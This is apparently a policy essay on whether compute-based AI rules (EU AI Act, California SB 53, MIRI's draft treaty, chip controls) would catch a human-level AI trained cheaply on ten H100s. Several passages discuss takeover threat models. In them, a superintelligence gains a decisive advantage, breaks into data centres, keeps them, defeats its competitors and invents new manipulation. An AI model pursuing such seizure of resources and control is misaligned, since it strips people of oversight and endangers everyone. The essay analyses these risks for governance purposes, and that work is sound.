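Some people conclude that small developers would not be a serious threat, because big and hopefully responsible ones would always have better AI. Pilz and colleagues describe how a leading company's model could find flaws in software before weaker models exploited them, or detect disinformation that weaker models had written. Even if a small developer's model were equally good, the company could run many more copies of its own.

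In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes replies that some harms depend mainly on what an attacker's AI can do, however good other people's AIs are. He thinks one or a few AIs with von Neumann's scientific ability could probably arrange for a new deadly pathogen to be made and released. A much better AI in a company's data centre would not prevent this unless its owners used it to build defences that worked in time.

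Byrnes doubts that organisations with powerful AI would protect the world from dangerous AI. His example is gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. When he wrote in 2023, governments had not banned it, even though they had great power and access to many clever people. Most of these people and institutions weren't working on the problem, some had tried and failed, and a few were making it worse. He expects the same of organisations with powerful AI, which may fail to coordinate, face a threat that is easier to carry out than to stop, or have other priorities.

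His argument is related to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 vulnerable world hypothesis. Bostrom suggests that some future technology may make it so easy to devastate civilisation that somebody almost certainly will, unless societies become far better at stopping individuals from doing so and at coordinating globally. As an example, he imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from common materials. Governments would still have had bigger bombs, but these would not have prevented the destruction of many cities.

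The risk of disaster would depend heavily on how many actors could build a dangerous system if training were cheap. If 30,000 actors could, and each independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of no disaster would be 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%. With five actors and the same odds for each, it would be 99.95%.

But the hypothesis is conditional, and cheap general AI might not be a technology of this kind. An AI that can design a pathogen removes only part of the difficulty of making one. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and a person or machine to do the laboratory work, and the authorities can watch for all of these. Defenders can also stockpile protective equipment and improve ventilation before they know what the threat will be.

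Tucker and colleagues add that defensive tools spread along with offensive ones, so wider access does not necessarily mean more harm. A program that finds software flaws helps attackers, but it also helps developers fix those flaws before release. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Garfinkel and Dafoe, which found that greater investment affected the balance between attack and defence very differently across military technologies. They suspect that biotechnology strongly favours the attacker. For example, a very good protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model designed.

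Recent experience in computer security supports both sides. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

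Epoch AI tested one such delay. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, the corrected code can become public before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned fixes of this kind into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Releasing updates faster would have helped the defenders, but better AI for finding flaws would not have, because they had already found and repaired these ones.

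Byrnes's argument is strongest where protection depends on many slow organisations, or where an attack does irreversible damage before anyone can respond. A lead in AI is more useful where one company can protect all its users at once, as a cloud provider can by repairing its own servers. The lead does not help in either case if its owner uses it only to make money.

Widespread use of weaker AI might also offer some protection. Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AI systems could use up the "free energy" that a dangerous one would otherwise exploit, such as profitable opportunities, insecure computers and idle chips. Byrnes doubts this would be enough. He thinks that even if moderately capable AIs had been in use everywhere for five years, a superintelligence would find opportunities they had missed, and could outbid or defeat them all.

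If so, the first superintelligence would matter more than the next ten thousand. Byrnes thinks it would probably have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could defeat all its competitors if it chose to. It might use this advantage to stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, for instance by breaking into every data centre and improving its security, but it could also keep the data centres for itself.

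## What would compute-based rules still catch?

Most laws on advanced AI apply only to models trained with a very large amount of compute. A human-level AI trained for $42,000 would fall far below every compute limit described here. European Union officials could still regulate the finished system if they found out about it, but California's law has no similar provision.

### Why regulators chose compute

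A developer needs compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these to regulate because it has four useful properties. The table shows what happens to each property when ten H100s are enough.

| Property | Why it holds for a frontier training run | With ten H100s |
|---|---|---|
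| Detectable | Thousands of chips need a large building and a great deal of power | Two servers draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly what a home car charger uses |
| Excludable | Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it | Still true of each chip, but the developer needs only ten of about 34 million |
| Quantifiable | Officials can count chips and calculate how many operations they perform | Still true, but many harmless projects have the same total |
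| Concentrated supply | TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML sells | Still true of new chips, but ten old ones are enough |

Compute-based rules would not detect dangerous projects at all, even though officials could still count chips and control the supply of new ones. The rules would also fail in practice to deny a developer compute, because a regulator would have to keep the developer away from nearly every AI chip in the world.

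Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance has limits of this kind. It works best when a dangerous ability takes a lot of compute, compute is expensive, and the work has to happen in a large data centre. None of these conditions holds in Byrnes's scenario. Sastry and colleagues also note that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a powerful system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took little compute to train, less than 1e23 FLOP. They say governments will need other policies for dangerous models that need similarly little compute.

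They also advise governments to leave small-scale computing and consumer hardware alone, because monitoring them would threaten privacy and give officials too much power. Rules for data-centre AI chips affect few people, since these chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips in 2022. A rule strict enough to cover ten H100s would affect universities and start-ups, and one that covered a single RTX 4090 would affect people who play games at home.

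### The rules in late 2026

One of the two compute limits in the EU's AI Act is 1e25 FLOP of training compute. Officials presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than this has the most advanced capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk" (Article 51, European Commission online edition, July 2026). Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

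The lower limit helps determine which models count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set it at 1e23 FLOP for models that can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Developers of these models have lighter duties, such as documenting how the model works and publishing a summary of its training data.

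An earlier draft set the lower limit at 1e22 FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions, *EU Commission* (2025). Byrnes's training run of 2e22 FLOP would have exceeded that. The Commission raised the limit because several of its examples below 1e23 were research models from academic groups and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The researchers whom Byrnes expects to make the key discovery might well work for such organizations.

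President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs of more than 1e26 operations, or more than 1e23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and several US states have since taken up the issue.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 1e26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. These developers must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also uses revenue as a criterion.

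Export controls apply to hardware, not training runs. The United States began restricting sales of H100-class chips to China in 2022, extended the restrictions to the RTX 4090 in 2023, and has changed the rules several times since. These controls limit where chips can go, but they do not stop a company in California from buying ten H100s. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, proposed a way to verify where advanced chips are after export.

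### One small company under every rule

Suppose a company with no revenue trains a human-level AI using 2e22 FLOP, about eight weeks' work for ten H100s.

| Rule | What it covers | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU systemic-risk presumption | Training above 1e25 FLOP | None: the run is 500 times too small, though officials could designate the model |
| EU guide to general-purpose models | Training above 1e23 FLOP, with output such as language | The run is five times too small, but the model's abilities would bring it under the Act once it is on the EU market |
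| California's SB 53 | Training above 1e26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | None: the run is 5,000 times too small |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same two tests, from January 2027 | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Uses revenue as well | The company has no revenue, so it falls below any revenue test |
| US chip export controls | Advanced chips going to restricted destinations | None inside the United States; a company in China would need only ten chips |
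| Chip Security Act (2025 bill) | The location of exported advanced chips | At most, officials learn where the chips are, and not what they are computing |

Export controls would be hard to enforce at this scale. Sastry and colleagues report that people already try to evade them by smuggling chips, using chips the rules do not cover, or renting computing time abroad. These methods are much easier for someone who needs ten chips than for someone who needs 100,000.

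#### Could the EU act anyway?

The EU's rules are the most likely to cover the company, because their compute limits are only presumptions. The European Commission says that a model trained with less than 1e23 FLOP still counts as general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can competently do a wide range of tasks, as a human-level AI clearly could.

Officials could also designate a brain-like system as a systemic risk, on their own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the criteria they must consider, which include the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the training compute. The system might look unremarkable on all of these, but it would stand out on two other listed criteria, autonomy and the ability to learn new tasks.

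Regulators would first have to be told about the model. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the test for the most advanced capabilities, or of learning that it will. Under the 2025 guidelines, only the threshold of 1e25 FLOP currently triggers this duty for a model trained from scratch. The company's model would fall below that threshold, so the company would not have to report it, however capable it was.

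Regulators also get less warning from small developers. They expect a large developer to estimate its compute before training starts and to notify them early if the total is likely to pass 1e25 FLOP. A small developer has no such duty, and the Act does not cover models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the EU market.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model reaches the market even if its developer only offers it as a free download, or only uses it internally for work that is essential to a service for other people. But if superintelligence arrives before any release, as Byrnes expects, the Act might not apply until it is too late.

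The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a company without revenue could be fined up to €15 million. A fine that large could bankrupt it, but officials would first have to discover the model and show that the company broke a rule.

#### What if the run were larger?

The company's failed experiments would not push it over a limit. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers can leave out compute whose only benefit was what the researchers learned from it. Even if the company had to count a hundred trial runs of 2e22 FLOP each, the total would be 2e24 FLOP, a fifth of the limit for systemic risk.

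The American limits would also miss runs much larger than Byrnes expects. Even on Dalrymple's high estimate for the brain, a training run that matched the brain's efficiency would use 6.3e25 FLOP to reproduce a human upbringing. Its developer would fall outside California's law, although the run would be about six times the EU's limit for systemic risk.

### The dispute over thresholds

Compute thresholds also have critics who do not expect brain-like AI. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion, because better data and training made up for the difference in size. She also says that governments never justified their choice of 1e25 or 1e26 FLOP as thresholds.

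Since then, inference has become a bigger problem for these rules. A model can often do better if it spends more computation on each answer, and this does not add to its training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this might make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. The effect has limits, since a GPT-4-level model might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times as much inference compute. Counting inference toward the threshold would make the rule depend on how each customer used the model, which is much harder to check than training compute.

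Developers can also stay below a limit through distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distillation can give them comparable abilities with much less compute. The Commission's guidelines make it easier to stay below the limit, because they let developers leave the compute used to train the original model out of their count. Fine-tuning is also hard to regulate by compute, since it typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the main training run.

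Some of these criticisms are more relevant to brain-like AI than others. Distillation and fine-tuning both start from a model that someone has already trained, perhaps under regulation, so officials have at least one large developer to watch. They would have no such developer to watch if a brain-like system were trained from scratch.

#### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agree that compute is a crude measure of risk, but defend it as a first filter. Regulators would use it to decide which models need further scrutiny, then test those models before deciding what the developer must do. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. Tests of a model's abilities are more informative, but nobody can run them before the model exists.

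Using compute thresholds as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that some large models are harmless, because later tests can clear those models. It is a weaker answer to the problem of missed dangerous models, which brain-like AI would cause, because regulators may never test them.

Heim and Koessler recognise that compute would become a less useful measure if a new paradigm replaced deep learning. They expect any such change to be gradual, which would give regulators time to adjust. Their case for thresholds is strong for current AI, but it assumes that the sudden change Byrnes expects and worries about won't happen.

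#### Moving the limit

Governments could lower their limits. The EU's law requires the Commission to update them when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

A limit low enough for Byrnes's case would cover a huge number of ordinary models. The Commission's guidelines estimate the training compute of eight models with around a billion parameters, and all eight estimates are above 2e22 FLOP. One of these models has only 600 million parameters, and its developer would have the same duties as the developer of Grok 4 if the systemic-risk limit were 1e22 FLOP. MIRI's draft international agreement uses much lower limits than current law, but it is meant to halt dangerous development, an aim most governments do not share.

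Growth in conventional AI is also a reason to raise the limits. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 1e25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 1e26. Checking so many could overwhelm regulators. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms can justify lowering a limit, because they make a given amount of compute more dangerous, or raising it, because they bring more small developers under the rules.

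Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a fixed percentage of the models released each year, and an index that combines several measures of risk. If the threshold were based on compute alone, it would rise with the compute used by the largest language models, making it even more likely than a fixed threshold to miss brain-like AI. An index that included measured abilities could catch brain-like AI, but only if somebody found the system and tested it.

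### Would watching large clusters still help?

Even if the finished method needs only ten chips, its early versions may need large clusters. Greenblatt's example of an early version would take 2e25 FLOP by Byrnes's figures, which is twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk but a fifth of California's.

The EU's stricter rules might apply to the run automatically for only a fairly short time, and California's would not apply automatically at all. If training became three times as efficient each year, the run would fall below the EU's 1e25 threshold for those rules in less than eight months. It would stay above the lower threshold of 1e23 for almost five years.

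#### Running many copies

Large-scale use would be easier to detect than training. Running a million minds at 1e14 FLOP/s each would take about 330,000 H100s at 30% utilisation. The chips alone would draw more than 230 megawatts, which is too much to hide in an office.

Current thresholds mostly apply to training, however. Biden's executive order did have a rule covering clusters that could perform more than 1e20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s, enough to run 300,000 minds at 30% utilisation. The company's ten H100s would have fallen short by a factor of 10,000, but the rule would have covered anyone who ran the finished system at very large scale in one place.

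The EU's rules might apply to such a deployment indirectly, because Byrnes expects brain-like AI to keep learning while it works. The Commission's guidelines count computation that directly changes a model's parameters. A million copies at 1e14 FLOP/s each would perform 1e25 FLOP in about 28 hours. If 1% of that computation counted as learning, the copies would reach the 1e25 FLOP limit in just under four months. But the Act's explanation of training compute refers to work done before deployment, so it is unclear whether this learning would count.

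Monitoring data centres would also do nothing about harms that need only a few copies. On the same assumptions, ten H100s could run about 30 minds, more than enough for the pathogen attack that Byrnes describes. Sastry and colleagues warn that a single copy of a model needs so little compute that officials would struggle to find the computers running it. Monitoring large clusters could therefore limit the size of an AI workforce, but could not reliably stop a small group from using a few very capable systems.

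#### Buying time

Sastry and colleagues expect better algorithms and cheaper chips to put a growing number of dangerous abilities beyond the reach of compute governance. They suggest using the largest, most governable clusters to build defences before that happens. This plan is sensible if large developers reach those abilities first. Regulators could then learn what the new systems can do, and the developers could start repairing software or preparing for new pathogens while few others had the same abilities.

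But if a small team made the discovery, regulators watching data centres would see nothing unusual. They would have no extra time unless the team told them or its work attracted attention.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes thinks it would be "only marginally helpful" for governments to know where all the giant data centres are and what code they are running. This assumes that a handful of chips can train a superintelligence and that the method is already known, so tens of thousands of actors can use it. It also assumes that language models will never become superintelligent, though he admits he could be wrong. If they did, monitoring large clusters would be much more useful.

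If all of these assumptions hold, his conclusion is reasonable. The first is the weakest, since his estimate of training compute has much less support than his estimate of what a brain needs to run. But even if his training estimate were modestly too low, the current rules would still miss the training run. It would reach the EU's limit for systemic risk only if it took 500 times as much compute as he expects, and California's only if it took 5,000 times as much. A run at the EU's limit would cost about $21 million and take nearly 80 years on ten H100s, so the developer would need a large cluster that regulators could find.

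## Which governance options work when training is cheap?

A government that can't detect a small training run can still try to influence the people who might carry it out, control the chips they would use, or limit the harm they could do. Four questions help compare these options: what officials would have to observe, whom they would have to reach, how much liberty or useful research people would lose, and whether the option works before anyone knows the algorithm or only afterwards. Timing matters a great deal in Byrnes's scenario because if 30,000 actors know the method, a rule that stops 99% of them still leaves 300 who could build a superintelligence.

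### A treaty to halt training and research

MIRI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, has produced one of the strictest proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

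Under the draft, anyone could train a model with up to 1e22 FLOP. Between 1e22 and 1e24, developers would have to submit their code and data in advance, get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and use only techniques on an approved list. Larger runs would be illegal. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that its government had declared and that inspectors could visit.

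Byrnes's 2e22 FLOP run would need approval and would almost certainly not get it, because a new learning method would not be on the list. But the team would not have to declare its ten H100s, because they fall below the limit for clusters. Even two full servers of eight H100s each would not exceed that limit.

Scher and colleagues chose these limits to work together for conventional AI. They calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 1e24 FLOP, but only about a week to reach 1e22. At that speed, the same chips could finish Byrnes's run in two weeks. The draft allows officials to lower the cluster limit, perhaps to eight H100s, which would cover the ten-chip team, but officials would still have to find the team. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below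 100 to be quite difficult to find.

The run is also only twice the approval threshold. If Byrnes's estimate is more than double the true figure, or if efficiency triples each year and the team waits eight months, the team could train the system without approval.

#### Restricting the research itself

Scher and colleagues would limit training and also restrict research that greatly reduces the compute needed for general AI, because better algorithms would make small runs more dangerous. Governments would allow "controlled" research under monitoring and ban "prohibited" research, including funding, teaching or publishing it. The notes to the draft list brain-inspired AI as a field that officials might add to the restrictions if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

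This condition is a problem if Byrnes is right that the method will look unimportant until two years or less before superintelligence. The head of the treaty's technical body could extend the restrictions immediately, for up to 30 days without further approval, but the central papers might already be online by then.

Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Perhaps tens of millions have some basic technical knowledge of AI. Governments could feasibly track the leading companies' staff, but a neuroscientist who found the brain's learning rule might not be among them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an alternative paradigm might need only a few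 researchers and ordinary hardware, and that their treaty would not be robust if such a paradigm succeeded.

One of the draft's less drastic provisions may be more useful here. Each country would set up a secure channel for researchers to report dangerous discoveries made by accident. A small team could then report an alarming result before posting the code, provided it recognised the danger and trusted the officials.

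Forethought argues that research bans may be less necessary than MIRI thinks. If most improvements save a lot of compute only in large runs, limiting the size of runs also limits the value of new algorithms. By the same reasoning, algorithms are harder to suppress while training runs keep growing, because good methods are easier to recognise in large runs. This is a good argument for capping conventional training runs, but a cap would not protect against a method that already works on ten H100s.

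### Can governments keep an algorithm secret?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes calls it "a hell of an ask" to regulate researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results. He thinks such regulation is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time, and he doubts that governments would ever treat papers about toy models like nuclear secrets.

Byrnes cites encryption as a precedent. The United States classed encryption software as a munition, and the State Department restricted it under arms-export rules until 1996. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge ruled that the licensing rules violated freedom of speech, and a panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's decision so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they ruled. Byrnes says courts struck down the restrictions as unconstitutional,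 which makes the outcome sound more final than it was. The case suggests that American restrictions on publishing AI code would face a serious challenge, but it did not settle whether they would be lawful.

Nuclear weapons are the main precedent on the other side. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about how to make them is secret from the moment somebody creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about hydrogen bomb design. It later dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine was constitutional.

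The scarcity of enriched uranium and plutonium has reinforced nuclear secrecy. Someone who obtains a bomb design still can't build the bomb without one of these materials, which governments can guard. A person who obtained a brain-like learning algorithm would need only ten chips of a kind that many companies already own. Encryption is therefore the closer comparison, because anyone with an ordinary computer could run encryption software once they had a copy.

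The US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets government agencies forbid private inventors who apply for patents from publishing or using their inventions. Scher and colleagues report that officials have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography. But officials don't see an invention until the inventor applies for a patent, and researchers who post their code online may never apply.

Scientists sometimes agree to limit their own research. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists who were worried about their work agreed on voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms and ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. But Byrnes thinks most people trying to replace language models sincerely believe their work makes AI safer, so they have little reason to hold back.

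Restricting research has serious drawbacks even when it works. It would stop some harmless work, and a government that tracks researchers could abuse that power. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if a private company built a controllable superintelligence, between one and ten people might end up in charge of it. Their argument is strongest if superintelligence is near and a ban would prevent it. For brain-like AI, a ban might have most of these drawbacks and still fail to stop the team that builds it.

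### Campaigns against language models

Political support for any such restrictions would probably come from people alarmed by existing AI. Byrnes worries that their campaigns will help researchers who are trying to replace language models with a new learning algorithm. If the public message is that language models are dangerous, these researchers can agree and present their algorithm as the safer choice. Byrnes says researchers already describe such work with words that safety researchers also use, like "controllability", "robustness" and "interpretability". He expects them to convince themselves, their colleagues and government regulators that it is safer.

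Byrnes also gives the campaigners' likely reply. People concerned about AI spent decades warning about a future technology in general terms, and almost nobody listened. The public paid attention only once people could see language models for themselves. Byrnes has no answer to this and is unsure what the campaigners should do.

Laws that don't depend on one type of AI would solve part of the problem. Scher and colleagues define AI broadly, warning that a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to develop something the definition doesn't cover. A campaign could also use language models as its example but ask for limits on any system with dangerous abilities. Researchers could still present their work as safer, but officials would have a reason to ask for evidence.

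Byrnes's worry is plausible, but his evidence is a few examples of how researchers describe their work. These examples don't show that campaigns have moved money or talented people into brain-like AI. The campaigns might also build institutions that are useful against any kind of advanced AI. Byrnes partly accepts this benefit when he says that outreach about AI in general is worthwhile.

### Regulating companies instead of models

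Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large AI developers, whatever models they train. The rules might apply to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on computing or AI research. The proposal is meant for the five to ten American firms that spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on frontier systems.

They partly anticipate brain-like AI in their case against compute thresholds, where they consider methods that need less compute, designs discovered by automated research, and systems that keep learning after release. A rule that covers the whole company avoids these problems.

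If a large company discovered the method, this approach would be much better than a compute threshold, because a run on ten H100s would fall under the same rules as the company's biggest projects. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that such rules could also cover how a company protects new algorithmic secrets and whether it watches for sabotage by its own staff. Both would matter if a thief needed only a short document to copy the method.

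An obscure team would fall below the proposal's spending trigger. Even a hundred full training runs of 2e22 FLOP each would cost only about $4.2 million, far less than any company in the proposal spends. Lowering the trigger to that level would bring in many ordinary start-ups.

Regulators would need an informant to learn about a small team. Whistleblower protection is common in existing rules on advanced AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, although New York's RAISE Act is an exception. Such protection costs little and could work however few chips a project used. But a team of five has few potential informants, and they may all be friends who believe in the project.

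### Testing what a system can do

A rule could instead apply to any system that shows a dangerous ability, such as planning a cyberattack without human help. This would be fairer than a very low compute limit, because it would exempt harmless small models. It would also catch a brain-like system that fell below existing thresholds, provided somebody tested it.

Scher and colleagues would prefer limits based on ability, but they settle for compute limits because a test of ability has to come early enough to be useful. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts still disagree about which properties should cause alarm.

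A cooperative developer could reduce the risk by pausing to test at regular intervals. If a run takes eight weeks, ten equally spaced tests would leave less than six days of training between them. This would be a sensible precaution because Byrnes thinks a single run might turn an unimpressive system into a superintelligence. The developer would also need tests it trusted and a clear rule about when to stop.

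Passing a test would mean less for brain-like AI than for a model with fixed parameters. Byrnes expects such a system to keep learning, so it might fail to understand something during the test and work it out a week later. Developers could repeat the tests or prevent the system from learning after approval. Preventing learning would remove much of the system's value, and someone else might run a copy without that restriction.

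### Liability and insurance

Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so it gives them a reason to be careful without requiring officials to approve each training run. *Liability for Misuse of Models* discusses another proposal by Dean Ball, for harm that customers do with a company's models. Private organisations would set safety standards, and the government would license these organisations and review their licences periodically. Ball intends a different system to replace this one once people know more about the risks in practice.

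The scheme suits companies that have customers and substantial assets. Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets causes $10 billion in damage. Its owners can lose only one ten-thousandth of what the accident costs everyone else, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them little reason to be cautious. If the team builds a superintelligence before releasing any product, rules about customers' misuse won't apply. And a court can't compensate anyone after a disaster that kills most people.

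Compulsory insurance could partly solve the problem of developers who are too poor to pay for the harm they cause. An insurer that might have to pay for an accident would have a reason to demand tests or refuse to cover a dangerous project. But somebody must check that the developer is insured, as the police do with drivers. A cloud company could ask for proof before renting out its chips, but nobody would routinely check a team that owned ten H100s.

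Liability could extend to investors, universities and cloud companies that knowingly support a dangerous project. They have more money than a small team and could stop the work before it causes harm. But they might become reluctant to support harmless research if the law did not clearly define what counts as dangerous. Byrnes thinks liability rules might be slightly helpful but has no strong opinion about them.

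### Controlling the chips

The world has about 34 million H100-equivalents. If officials registered 99.9% of them, the unregistered chips would still equal 34,000 H100s, enough to supply 3,400 teams with ten each. A chip register can therefore be complete enough to prevent a secret data centre but not to prevent brain-like training.

Controls on consumer hardware would involve far more devices. In 2022, a rule covering all high-end chips would have applied to at least 100 times as many chips as a rule covering only data-centre AI chips. Most of the owners would have no interest in training AI. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and say it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so".

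On-chip mechanisms could in principle save inspectors from visiting every computer. A chip might report what it is doing, or stop working unless it receives regular permission. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that engineers would need two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a government secretly trying to cheat. They think engineers could then modify existing chips in another one to two years, but only if officials already knew where the chips were.

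Some of these mechanisms also rely on how current AI works. Training a large language model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does, so inspectors could restrict a cluster to slow connections that let it run models but not train them. This would fail against brain-like AI, which might train on one or two servers and would keep learning while running.

Nobody could design a chip to block the algorithm before it was discovered. Afterwards, designers might make new chips that detect it, but programmers could disguise the algorithm and older chips would still run it. A chip that ran only approved programs would be harder to get around. But it would also require people to get permission for ordinary programming, which is a very heavy burden for a measure that would take years to cover most computers.

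### Making harm harder

If governments can't control who builds dangerous AI, they can try to limit the harm it does. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this adaptation, by analogy with preparing for climate change instead of reducing emissions. They argue that it becomes more important as training gets cheaper. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to offer GPT-3's performance for a tenth of what the original had cost to train two years earlier. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. The authors think that overseeing ever smaller developers would become impractical and undesirable.

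Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain of five steps. Someone develops an AI, other people get access to it, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Adaptation acts only on the last three steps. "Avoidance" makes dangerous use harder or less attractive, "defence" prevents an attempt from succeeding, and "remedy" limits the damage if it succeeds.

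The pathogen attack that Byrnes describes shows how this could work. An attacker may need synthetic DNA, and the companies that make it can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. Many already do so. This is avoidance, and it works the same way whether the attacker's AI cost $42,000 or $1 billion to train. Good ventilation and protective masks are defences because they prevent infections after a release, while fast vaccine production is a remedy.

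An attacker can try to evade screening by looking for a supplier that doesn't check orders, splitting a sequence among several suppliers, or buying a machine that makes DNA. An AI might also design a pathogen unlike any in the database. Requiring every supplier to screen orders, and extending the rule to sellers of the machines, would close some of these gaps while affecting far fewer people than controls on computers would.

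Similar measures exist for cyberattacks. Bernardi and colleagues suggest sharing information about threats, keeping spare infrastructure, and planning fast repairs. None of these requires knowing how the attacker's AI works, so governments can start before the discovery. They would also help against conventional AI and human attackers, which makes them easier to justify if brain-like AI never arrives.

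Scher and colleagues think adaptation is worthwhile but insufficient. Some attacks may be much cheaper to carry out than to prevent, and even where defenders eventually gain the advantage, attackers may hold it until everyone has installed the defence. A superintelligence might also invent weapons or forms of manipulation that nobody had prepared for.

These objections are strong when the threat is a superintelligence trying to take control, but much weaker when it is a criminal with an AI as good as a human expert, because the criminal still has to buy materials and get past physical defences. Byrnes doubts that AI will stay at that level for long. If he is wrong about that but right about cheap training, adaptation would be one of the few options that still work after the algorithm has spread.

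### Keeping a lead secret

If the group that discovers the method keeps it secret and is far ahead, it could voluntarily slow down. The group, or several companies working together, could use the extra time to make small improvements and test each one before continuing. Byrnes says this is possible but doesn't expect anyone to do it.

He estimates that this would gain months at best, partly because he thinks little research would remain. If a rival knew enough to start and had 30 person-years of work left, 100 researchers could finish in less than four months, assuming they could divide the work efficiently. A large company could assign 100 people as soon as it heard a credible rumour.

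The lead might last for years if a team recognised the method's importance while it was still obscure and stopped publishing. However, Byrnes expects the central ideas to be public by then. The strategy can therefore gain more than months only if somebody recognises the danger while it is still easy to miss.

Secrecy would also prevent independent researchers from checking the group's work and society from preparing for the particular system it was building. If the group told everybody, rivals would start similar work at once. It could instead tell a few trusted experts or a government, though each additional person told would increase the risk of a leak.

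Governments could make cooperation easier without knowing who will make the discovery. Byrnes suggests that they announce that AI companies may work together on safety without breaking competition law. Such a promise would take little effort and could be ready in advance. It would not solve the larger problem that a secret group would be making decisions for everyone, with no outside check on its judgement or its motives.

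### Finishing the safety work first

Byrnes would prefer that researchers do the safety work before brain-like AI looks relevant. They would need to learn how to give such a system goals that are safe for people, and to write procedures for testing it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Byrnes himself works on the goals problem. Nobody has the algorithm for brain-like AI yet, but scientists can already study the brain.

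He thinks waiting for early brain-like systems to help with safety research would probably be a mistake. Once they could contribute, they would find it much easier to invent superintelligence, because most of the work needed for that would already be done. He supports using language models for the research now. AI agents have become better at engineering since he wrote, so they could speed up some of this work, even if people still have to judge the ideas.

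If a full training run costs $42,000, a careful team can afford to discard a system that fails a safety test and start again. A company that had spent $1 billion on the same run would be under much more pressure to release the system. The careful team could also repeat a test on several independently trained systems, although each eight-week run would give a rival more time.

The research would be useful only if the people who built the system knew about it and chose to apply it. Nobody can predict who they will be, so the instructions would have to be public, easy to follow and not much slower than the unsafe alternative. If Byrnes is right that the first superintelligence could defeat all its competitors, persuading the first team would matter far more than persuading the rest. Otherwise, thousands of later developers would also have to follow the instructions, and some of them would want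 a dangerous system.

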